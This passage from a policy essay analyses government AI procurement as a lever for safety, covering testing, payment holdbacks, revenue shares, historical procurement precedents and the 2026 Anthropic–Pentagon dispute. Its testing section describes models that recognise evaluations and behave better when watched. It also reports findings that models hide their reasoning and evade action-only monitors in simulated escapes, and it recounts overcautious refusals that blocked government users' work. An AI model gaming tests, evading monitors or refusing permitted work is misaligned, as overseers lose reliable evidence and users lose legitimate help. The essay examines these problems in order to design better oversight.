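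A government could keep two groups of testers. The first would work with developers as CAISI does now and pass nothing to the purchasing agency except warnings of immediate danger. The second would run the test that determines payment. This would need more specialists, who are already scarce, and developers would have to believe that the two groups didn't talk to each other.

### When the model recognises the test

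AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, perhaps because the task is too neat or the files look invented, and may act differently as a result. The Orange Book's evaluators never had to worry that an operating system would behave better because they were watching.

Suppose a model breaks its permissions in 4% of real tasks. It recognises three-quarters of the government's test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The testers will then measure

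4% × (1 − 0.75) = 1%

and the model will pass a test that allows 2%. Running more tasks of the same kind doesn't help, because the testers only become more certain of the wrong number. They can't easily correct for it either, since they don't know how often the model recognised them. A measured rate of 1% would mean a true rate of 2% if the model spotted half of the tests, and 10% if it spotted nine in ten.

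Testers can make their tasks more realistic, for example by copying them from real work. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test, but this second check is getting weaker. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what that reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to attempt simulated escapes from a weakly secured environment, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

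Inspectors given access to a model's reasoning under a three-year contract might therefore learn less from it in the third year than in the first. If the contract also penalised suspicious reasoning, it could speed up this decline, because the easiest way for a developer to comply would be to train the model to write reasoning that looks more innocent. The government would do better to require developers to keep the reasoning readable and not penalise its content during training, and to check compliance using training records.

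### What to pay for

Testing is still useful. A failed test shows a real problem, and the government can safely refuse to pay. A pass is weaker evidence, so paying the full sum as soon as a model passes would be a mistake.

The government could hold back part of the price until the model had been in use for some time. Suppose a developer could save $50 million by doing only enough safety work to pass the test, and there was a 30% chance that the shortcut would come to light within two years. The threat of losing the money would deter it only if the government held back more than

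$50 million ÷ 0.3 = $167 million

which is less than 6% of a contract worth $3 billion. If the chance of discovery were only 5%, the government would have to hold back $1 billion. Better monitoring after the sale thus makes the contract cheaper to enforce.

A developer that loses money whenever a fault appears has a reason not to look for faults. The contract could let the developer keep the payment if it reported the fault before anyone else did and fixed it within a set time. Even then, the government would need its own inspectors to look for faults the developer did not report.

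Testers can also test AI control measures, which don't rely on the model's good behaviour. They instruct the model, or a human expert playing its part, to do harm, and check whether the developer's monitors stop it. It matters less if the model recognises this test, because it has been told to misbehave, but it still matters if the model doesn't try its hardest. The UK institute's findings suggest that models will also become harder for monitors to stop each year.

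A buyer can verify some conditions without testing the model's behaviour. An inspector can count the people in a secure room, check that a data link is no faster than the contract allows, and confirm that testers received, on the agreed date, a version of the model without safeguards. The government can already tie most of the payment to these conditions. It could also pay a smaller sum for each period in which repeated, changing tests of the model's behaviour find no serious failure.

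## Whether government demand is large enough to change the models everyone uses

A government that can check a safety property still needs a developer that wants its business. The purchase's effect then depends partly on how much of the developer's income comes from the government, and partly on whether the developer includes the property in the models it sells to other customers. If the property is hard to leave out, even a government with a tiny share of sales could change every product, but a government that buys half of a company's output might still get only a separate version.

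### The government's share of revenue

The clearest figures come from Anthropic's March 2026 lawsuit to stop the Pentagon from blacklisting it, in which its executives had to show the court the value of its government business. They expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers in 2026, and more than $150 million from Defense Department contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic's annualised revenue had just passed $19 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026), so the public sector's expected share was about 2.6%.

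That share has probably shrunk since, because commercial sales grew so fast. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and the expected public-sector business will be 1% of it. The true share could be lower, since Anthropic had a reason to make its possible losses look large. It could also be higher, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where a government department may look like any other customer.

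OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Its 2025 Pentagon contract is worth at most $200 million over two years, or about 0.2% of its revenue at that rate.

Anthropic, Google and xAI received contracts of the same size. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the total depended on the Pentagon exercising all its options. When Anthropic signed in July 2025, its revenue for the previous six months was $1.2 billion, so $100 million a year would have been about 4% of its revenue. At its revenue pace in the third quarter of 2026, the same amount would be 0.15%. The Pentagon also lost its dominance of the software market while it was promoting the programming language Ada, but that decline took well over a decade.

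The US government as a whole spends much more on AI. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* puts federal AI obligations at $7.2 billion in 2026, up from $675 million in 2024. These figures cover all federal AI contracts, and many of the suppliers don't develop frontier models. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI had received the full $7.2 billion, it would have been only about 6% of their combined annualised revenue.

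Federal AI contracts have a potential value of $91.8 billion, including options the government may never exercise. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of that, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*. A large American purchase commitment would therefore almost certainly need the department's support. The department has good reason to want well-protected model weights, but less reason to want a model that often refuses requests.

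Fighter aircraft and vaccines for poor countries are very different markets.

| Seller | Public buyer | Approximate share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | All public-sector customers, as Anthropic projected in March | 1% |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | Pentagon, at the contract's ceiling | 0.2% |
| Pfizer's newer pneumococcal vaccine, 2011 | Gavi, at full supply and the higher price | 6% |
| Lockheed Martin, maker of the F-35 fighter, 2024 | US government | 73% |

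Governments are the only customers for new fighters, so Lockheed designs the aircraft they specify. Pfizer's position was more like that of an AI developer. Gavi and the governments it supported bought nearly all the pneumococcal vaccine used in the poorest countries, but Pfizer sold about $3.7 billion of the vaccine worldwide in 2011. Pfizer originally committed to supply 30 million doses a year, which at $7 each would have brought in $210 million annually.

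Pfizer developed a four-dose vial for the countries Gavi supports. It could do this without changing the single-dose product it sold elsewhere, and Gavi didn't need that product to change. But a government that wants safer AI for the public needs more than a special version for its own use, because a developer could supply one and leave the public's models unchanged.

### What a small customer can still get

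Even a customer that provides 1% of revenue can get a developer to make a change if the change costs less than the customer's business is worth. The hypothetical government commitment of $1 billion a year would be about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but it would matter more to profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin that quarter was 11%, which implies a profit of about $7.4 billion a year, excluding some costs such as staff share awards. If Anthropic kept half of the $1 billion as profit, the contract would raise that figure by nearly 7%.

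Another way to judge the government's bargaining power is to compare it with Anthropic's biggest customers. The top five provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $2.2 billion each at an annual rate. To match that average, a government would need to spend more than four times what Anthropic expected from the whole public sector. The United States could afford that, but it would have to concentrate its purchases on one developer, whereas an advance market commitment is supposed to be open to all developers.

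The timing of an offer matters too. OpenAI's annualised revenue barely grew in the two months to the end of November and was 20% lower than the company had hoped. Fortune attributes the reported slowdown to a weak launch (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Landymore adds that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on operations in the last quarter and has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round. A company in that position might value a guaranteed three-year contract more than the contract's size suggests, because it could show it to investors. But $1 billion a year would fill only 8% of the $12.5 billion gap between OpenAI's annualised revenue and what it had hoped for.

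A government would find it much harder to get developers to accept a condition that reduced their sales to other customers. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. If a government required developers to screen out such customers before selling them anything, Anthropic might lose several times more revenue than it expected from the whole public sector. A government could more easily use its purchases to get developers to do security work that ordinary customers never notice.

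In 2025 developers wanted government customers enough to offer them their products for almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1. Google charged 47 cents an agency for Gemini, and xAI charged 42 cents for Grok. The companies presumably expected paying customers later, as well as some prestige.

These offers also suggest that the government missed an opportunity. If a developer would give up $200 million in normal fees to win federal users, the government could instead pay those fees and ask for up to $200 million of safety work in return. The government would spend more this way, which may be why officials preferred the discount. The discounts also make it politically awkward to pay extra for safety later, because a minister would have to explain why a product that used to cost $1 now costs several hundred million dollars.

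### What governments offer besides revenue

Government approval can affect a company's sales to other customers. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, more than ten times what it expected to lose directly from Defense Department contracts. Its chief commercial officer said the dispute had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions, and that more than 100 business customers had asked about the consequences of working with Anthropic.

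Anthropic's later growth makes the larger estimate look doubtful. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026) reports that by early April the company's annualised revenue exceeded $30 billion, and the number of business customers spending at least $1 million a year had doubled since the end of February to more than 1,000. The company might have grown faster without the dispute. In its October prospectus, it still warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

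Government approval may also attract fewer customers than a blacklisting drives away. A bank that uses a blacklisted model might lose its own government work, but a bank that chooses a model with a government safety certificate gains little unless regulators or insurers give it credit for doing so.

A government's choices affect companies that build on frontier models. The design software firm Figma used Claude for AI features in products it sold to federal agencies. In May 2026, Figma warned that it might lose government sales if the ban continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). If agencies accepted only models that met a safety standard, software firms would have a similar reason to choose such a model. Firms that used the same model for all their customers would also bring it to private users.

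The government could gain more influence by requiring contractors to use qualifying models for their own work. Anthropic said it might lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that depend on the Defense Department, so the business at stake was much larger than the Pentagon's own purchases. However, GSA's current AI clause exempts AI that a contractor uses only internally.

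Governments can offer AI developers some things that are hard to get elsewhere. Staff need official security clearances to work with classified material, and the draft standard for the highest level of AI security relies on government help with vetting. The Pentagon can also share information. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts provide for a two-way exchange of data. The Pentagon can also give developers a large new group of users through its AI portal. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two models were added on 31 August. A safety condition for entry to the portal would apply to all three developers at once.

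Land, electricity and permits may be worth more to AI developers than government purchases. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If faster permits and grid connections saved 0.5% of that, they would save $4 billion, more than the hypothetical government would spend on AI services in three years. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for frontier AI data centres, with conditions that included strong security and cooperation on model evaluations. President Trump revoked the order that July.

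A government that trades permits for safety or stops a model's release is no longer acting purely as a customer. A commentator in Fortune (2026) thought that after a standoff between Anthropic and the administration in June, OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. No purchase on the scale of the current contracts would give the government that much influence.

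### Which properties reach other customers

A developer that has agreed to build a safety property must decide whether to include it in every product. It will do so if the property is expensive to develop but cheap to copy and leaving it out would gain the company nothing. If ordinary customers dislike the property and the developer can easily remove it, the developer will make a separate version for the government.

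Leaving reputation aside, a separate version pays if

(share of public sales lost by including the property) × (public sales) > (annual cost of a separate version)

Suppose a developer sells $60 billion a year to non-government customers, and a stricter safeguard would reduce those sales by 0.1%, or $60 million a year. If a separate government version costs $20 million a year to maintain, the developer will make one. The government could prevent this by offering at least $40 million a year more for a safeguard that covers everyone than for one that covers only the government version.

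A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million by the estimate used earlier. If a separate version with the property required one extra run a year, a developer would keep a single version unless the property reduced its public sales by more than about 0.23%.

| Property | Can the developer confine it to government customers? | Who is likely to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters around the model | Easily, by changing a setting | Government users |
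| Refusals added late in training | Yes, by adjusting a second copy of the model | Depends on how much other customers mind |
| Removal of dangerous material from the main training data | Only by training another model | Users of every version from that run |
| Protection of model weights | Yes, by guarding only the government's copy | Everyone, if the contract covers every copy |
| Company-wide staff vetting and security | Only by creating a separate unit | Everyone |

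Protecting model weights is an unusual safety requirement because a model is easy to copy, but every copy needs protection. A government contract that covers every copy would therefore protect the public even if no other customer paid for it.

If a developer removes dangerous material, such as methods for enhancing a virus, from the training data, criminals can't get it from any version of the resulting model. But a government biodefence laboratory might want a model trained on that material, so the state could end up asking for the less safe version itself.

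Government editions of frontier models already exist. SiliconANGLE (March 2026) described ChatGPT Gov as a customised version for federal agencies that can run in Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reports that xAI created a government division in July 2025, when it announced its Pentagon contract. That summer, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov for national security agencies and said the model refused less often when users worked with classified information.

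The Pentagon has asked for looser safeguards too. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a contract document released through a freedom of information lawsuit describes a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording before signing. A government lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed contract, then told Biddle to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon looked into it.

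Whichever account is right, the draft shows that the Pentagon thought OpenAI could adjust refusals for a single customer. This flexibility is reassuring for the public when a government wants fewer safeguards, because the public version can stay as it is, but it also lets the developer confine any extra safeguards a government wants to the government's version.

Restrictions on how a government uses a model are even easier to confine to government customers. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes one such restriction, a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans. The ban limits what the Pentagon may do with the technology and requires no change to the ChatGPT that everyone else uses.

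The Orange Book's ratings had a similar result. Vendors put the modest C2 features into their standard products, while the much stricter A1 systems remained specialist products with few buyers.

### Cars that the US government bought

In 1964 Congress passed Public Law 88-515, which required cars bought for federal use to meet safety standards set by the General Services Administration. The law did not cover other cars, but supporters hoped that manufacturers would find it cheaper to put the required equipment in all their cars than to build a special line for the government.

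GSA's first list had 17 items, including padded dashboards, seat belt anchorages, steering columns that collapsed in a crash, and brakes with a backup circuit. The government bought well under 1% of the roughly nine million new cars sold in the United States each year. But several of the simpler items, such as padded dashboards and reversing lights, were standard on most American cars by the 1966 model year, before GSA's rules took effect. The new steering columns and brakes became common on 1967 models.

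GSA appears to have had a large effect for a small buyer, and the economics make that plausible. Once a manufacturer had redesigned a steering column, each additional one cost little, and a second assembly line for cars without it would have cost more than it saved. But manufacturers were also under growing political pressure. Ralph Nader attacked the industry's safety record in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in 1965, and the Senate held hearings on car safety in 1965 and 1966. A manufacturer that added safety features in those years may have been trying to please GSA, avoid regulation or prepare for it.

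In September 1966, Congress authorised national standards for all new cars. It told officials to base the first standards on existing ones and issue them by the end of January 1967. GSA's list was one of the few available. Most of the new rules took effect at the start of 1968.

The purchasing law thus probably persuaded manufacturers to introduce some features a year or two early, and it gave regulators tested requirements that they could apply to everyone. Only the later law could bind manufacturers that didn't care about government sales, or stop a company from removing a feature once attention had moved on. A government could likewise use an AI purchase commitment to test requirements that it might later put into law. But developers that expected this would have a reason to argue for weak requirements from the start.

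### The airbag order

In the mid-1980s GSA ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags. General Motors had sold roughly 10,000 cars with airbags in the 1970s and then stopped, and American manufacturers had shown little interest since. GSA's order was only about 0.05% of annual American car sales, but it gave Ford a reason to adapt an airbag to an ordinary family car. It also gave the government a fleet in which to observe real crashes. Ford later offered the airbag to other customers.

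At about the same time, in July 1984, the Transportation Department ordered manufacturers to install automatic protection, either airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves, in 10% of new cars from September 1986 and in all new cars from September 1989. The department would have dropped the rule if states with two-thirds of the population had passed suitable seat belt laws in time, but they did not. Many manufacturers chose automatic belts because they were cheaper. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags in all new cars from September 1997.

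Regulation was clearly the main reason airbags spread. A manufacturer that had to equip every car by 1989 had a far stronger reason to invest than one that hoped for another order of 5,000. The order did have one advantage, because GSA asked for airbags while the 1984 rule allowed a cheaper substitute. Ford's experience with the Tempos may also have made the technology look more practical to other manufacturers, but the order and the regulation came so close together that nobody can measure the order's separate effect.

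A frontier developer could treat a small AI order as Ford treated the Tempos, as a paid trial of something it might offer more widely. It would have less reason to go beyond the trial without the prospect of a law or strong customer demand.

### Green public buildings in California

The best evidence that public purchasing can change private markets without a mandate comes from construction. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for environmentally friendly design. These policies required nothing of private developers.

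Cities that adopt such policies tend to have residents who care more about the environment and might demand greener private buildings anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared these cities with similar ones that had no policy. They also looked at neighbouring cities, and used the environmental preferences of places further away to separate a policy's effect from the effect of local tastes.

Simcoe and Toffel found that private developers used LEED more often where the local government had adopted a purchasing policy, and that more local building professionals became accredited in the standard. They found effects in neighbouring cities as well. Their data end before California's mandatory green building code took effect in 2011, so the code can't explain the result, although some builders may have expected stricter rules.

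Simcoe and Toffel think the policies solved a coordination problem. Architects had little reason to learn the standard until clients asked for it, and clients had little reason to ask until they could find an architect who knew it. A city that ordered a few buildings to the standard gave architects a reason to learn it, and private clients could then hire those architects.

The private market for AI safety has a similar problem, because few firms can assess whether a developer protects its model weights against skilled thieves, and few customers ask for this. A government that paid for assessments at several developers would help train assessors, whom banks or insurers could later hire at lower cost. But the owner of a green building saves on energy and can charge higher rents, while a company that uses a well-protected AI model gets only a small part of the benefit of preventing its theft.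 Private demand for the assessments would therefore probably grow more slowly than demand for LEED did, unless insurers started to charge more for cover when a developer hadn't been assessed.

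## What suppliers can refuse: defence contractors and the Anthropic dispute

A government can spread safety practices through its purchases only if suppliers accept its terms. When they disagree, who gives way depends largely on what each side would do without a deal. A department with three good bids can choose another bidder, while a developer with millions of other customers can turn down the contract.

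Signing a contract changes those options. Suppose developer A offers a department an AI service for $100 million a year, and developer B offers an equally good one for $105 million. B will accept a certain safety condition and A won't. The department should choose B if it values the condition at more than $5 million a year, so A can safely refuse only minor conditions. Now suppose the department chose A, and the question comes up again a year later. Moving to B would cost an extra $40 million that year, because the department would have to retrain staff, rebuild connected software and get security approval for a new model. A can now safely refuse a condition worth up to $45 million to the department that year.

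Many firms compete for a contract, but the winner then gains knowledge and equipment that the losers lack, and the losers move on to other work. By renewal, the buyer may have only one realistic supplier. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

Defence shows how dependent a government can become on its suppliers. In the 1990s three companies competed to design the Joint Strike Fighter, now the F-35. The Pentagon eliminated McDonnell Douglas in 1996 and chose Lockheed Martin over Boeing in 2001. It later stopped buying the F-22, its other modern stealth fighter, and in 2011 it cancelled a second engine for the F-35, which left Pratt & Whitney as the only engine maker. Lockheed also depends on the Pentagon, since nobody else can authorise it to sell the aircraft. But a dispute that stops production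 hurts both of them, and the Pentagon has often given way.

### Bonuses that contractors nearly always earned

Many weapons contracts reimburse the contractor's costs and add an award fee. Every six or twelve months, a board of officials scores the contractor's work, and a senior official decides how much of that period's fee to pay. The fee is meant to motivate contractors when no formula can measure good performance, as is true of much of AI safety.

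In 2005 GAO, Congress's auditor, examined 93 of the 597 Pentagon contracts with award or incentive fees. It estimated that the Pentagon had paid $8 billion in award fees across all 597, largely regardless of results. The median contractor received 90% of the available fee.

| Programme | Growth in development cost | Share of available award fee paid |
|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 41% | 85% |
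| F/A-22 fighter | 47% | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 30% | 100% |
| SBIRS High missile-warning satellites | Nearly 100% | 74% |

A programme can go over budget even when the contractor does good work, because the Pentagon may have changed its requirements or set an unrealistic budget. But if nearly every contractor gets nearly the whole fee, the fee gives them little reason to try harder. GAO found that boards often scored contractors on qualities such as responsiveness and management, which are easier to rate highly than a finished weapon.

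About half of the award-fee contracts also allowed "rollover", which gave a contractor a second chance to earn a fee it had missed. For example, a contractor that missed a deadline in March could collect the lost fee in September.

The weakness lay partly in how the contracts were designed. The Pentagon later tied fees more closely to results, and federal rules ended rollover in 2009. GAO estimated that year that the tighter practice would save more than $450 million on eight programmes by the end of fiscal 2010.

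The main lesson for AI safety is that the panel judging a developer's safety case should sit outside the department that uses the model. Using a panel may be sensible when no court could judge the case, but officials who need the developer's continued cooperation are poorly placed to withhold its money. If the developer fails, the money for that period should lapse. Otherwise, the developer will treat the deadline for a safeguard as optional.

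### Accepting an unfinished fighter

The F-35 contracts also pay fees for on-time delivery, which depend only on the delivery date. In September 2025 GAO reported that Lockheed had delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days the year before. Under some of the contracts, Lockheed could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee. GAO concluded that the fees had largely failed to hold the contractors to their delivery dates.

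Much of the delay came from an upgrade to the aircraft's computers and displays. In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting aircraft with the new hardware because the software wasn't ready. Lockheed kept building them and parked them. A year later, the Pentagon began accepting aircraft with a reduced version of the software, which was good enough for training but not for combat. It initially withheld about $5 million per aircraft, roughly 6% of the price.

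The Pentagon had a clear contractual right to refuse the aircraft, and it did so for a year. But refusing them left squadrons without new jets, and no other company could supply them. Lockheed could reasonably expect the Pentagon to start accepting the aircraft again before the software was finished.

A government that relied on one AI model would be in a similar position if the model failed a safety test. Suspending the model would hurt the government's own staff as well as the developer, and the developer would know this. Withholding part of the payment is easier to sustain because it costs the government nothing.

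The other remedy is to keep a second supplier in use. In the earlier example, the department could give a fifth of its work to B, which would cost an extra $1 million a year at B's higher price, plus the expense of connecting two models. If some staff already knew B's model and it had security approval, a full switch might cost $10 million instead of $40 million. A could then refuse conditions worth about $14 million to the department, instead of $45 million.

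### Manuals the government doesn't own

Buyers also lose the ability to change suppliers when they fail to buy technical information about a product. To repair a weapon or have another firm make its parts, the armed forces need technical data, such as drawings and repair instructions, and the legal right to share it. In 2006 GAO described seven Army and Air Force programmes in which a lack of data rights had limited who could maintain the equipment. The Army tried to buy the data rights for the Stryker armoured vehicle after buying the vehicle itself, but the manufacturer declined to sell them.

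The F-35 has the same problem on a larger scale. GAO reported in 2023 that only about 55% of the aircraft could perform at least one of their missions that March, far below the Pentagon's goals. One of several causes was that military maintainers lacked technical data and had to rely on contractors. Early in the programme, the Pentagon expected Lockheed to manage most of the maintenance, so it did not buy everything it would need to do the work itself.

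Manufacturers have a fair reason to withhold some of this information. They paid for part of the research, and a rival with the drawings could copy the product. A government that demands all of it will pay more or attract fewer bidders.

To change developers, an AI buyer needs its own prompts and records, the software that connects the model to its systems, and a set of tests it can run on a replacement. To enforce a safety condition, it also needs the logs and training records that would prove a breach. It doesn't necessarily need the developer's weights or training methods. The government should get the right to what it needs before it signs, while a rival can still win the contract. After that, the developer can refuse, as the Stryker's maker did, or set its own price.

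### The Pentagon asks Anthropic to drop two limits

Frontier developers depend on governments much less than Lockheed does, since the public sector provides only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue. In a 2026 dispute, the Pentagon and Anthropic tested what each could do to the other. This account relies mainly on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which notes that the two sides dispute few of the facts.

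American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat the policy as a security risk at the time, and one of its agencies had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

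That autumn the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put wording similar to "for all lawful uses" into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

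Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's abilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that many other Pentagon vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply goods for national defence.

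Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found these threats hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential. But they are consistent as bargaining tactics, because the Defense Production Act would have taken away Anthropic's option to refuse and the label would have made refusing more expensive.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. The lost contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, but Hegseth's ban threatened the company's next-best option, selling to other customers, because it could frighten away every defence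 contractor.

The Pentagon could not stop using Claude quickly either. On 5 March, its chief information officer gave its branches 180 days to remove Claude. A day earlier, the Washington Post had reported that the military was using Claude in the war against Iran, according to *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026). Negotiations also continued. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks, emailed Amodei that they were "very close here".

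### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon holds that a private company should have no veto over military operations, because the President, unlike Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, answers to voters. It thinks a supplier's opinion of a lawful operation should not matter, just as a rifle maker does not choose the targets.

Michael set out the security argument in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, leaving the military reliant on a "black box" controlled by a company that had become hostile. Michael also said that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operations. He later said that the company's leaders had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. If that account is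 right, a commander might have had to wait for Anthropic's approval during an attack.

Michael also cited as evidence an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. The Pentagon thought a supplier that asks such questions might act on the answers.

The government's lawyers later based their case more on whether Anthropic could be trusted. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, they told appeal judges in May that Anthropic might add new limits to those it already had. They said the Pentagon had used the label rather than a milder measure because it had to act quickly.

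The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier creates an operational risk merely by being able to withhold, change or attach conditions to a critical technology. The institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. Its argument doesn't require Anthropic to have bad intentions, and it applies to any buyer that depends on a supplier, as the Army depends on the Stryker's manufacturer.

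### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic said its two limits reflected what its model could safely do. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address, so requiring surveillance to be lawful is a weak limit. For example, an agency could legally buy location records, browsing data and photographs from brokers and have a model combine them into a profile of every adult in a city, which no staff of human analysts could do.

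The company also denied that it could interfere in a battle. Once it has supplied a finished model to the Pentagon or a defence contractor, it can't alter the model, shut it down or see what users type. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no evidence to rebut this in the California case, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other developer's black-box model.

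Before the label, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how the military used Claude in the operation that an executive had questioned. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeal judges that a government that didn't trust the model could simply stop buying it.

If, as Anthropic says, it can't see how the military uses Claude, it can't tell whether the military is respecting its two prohibitions. These were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. It could discover a breach only through a leak, a news report or an admission, and its main remedy would then be to withhold the next model.

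### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. A 2010 law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and refers to the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product.

Anthropic won the first round in California on 26 March, when Lin temporarily blocked the 2010 label and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. GSA restored Claude to its catalogue a week later. The government had also retreated from Hegseth's announcement during the case. Its lawyers accepted that defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*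 (2026).

The appeals court in Washington, which was hearing the case under the 2018 law, refused on 8 April to suspend the other label. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Anthropic could therefore sell to civilian agencies but not sign new defence contracts. On 3 June the Pentagon reviewed its decision and reaffirmed the label (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

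Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism of the government, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the 2010 law covers sabotage by adversaries and that the Pentagon had no good reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The government was by then discussing how to use the company's newest model, Mythos, for sensitive work. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, but it could not order every other agency and contractor to shun a supplier it had rejected.

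The administration was divided. A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a security risk under the 2018 law. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's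 views on regulation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of malice, and had called the label "a spectacular overreach".

In fearing a sudden shutdown, the majority confused contractual limits with refusals by the model. The prohibitions that Anthropic wouldn't drop were contractual and could not make Claude stop working. Refusals come from training or from filters. The example that the government raised repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. That version refused some requests about the agency's work, and Anthropic then worked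 with the agency to fix the problem. The military's version has a monitor that records risk scores but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

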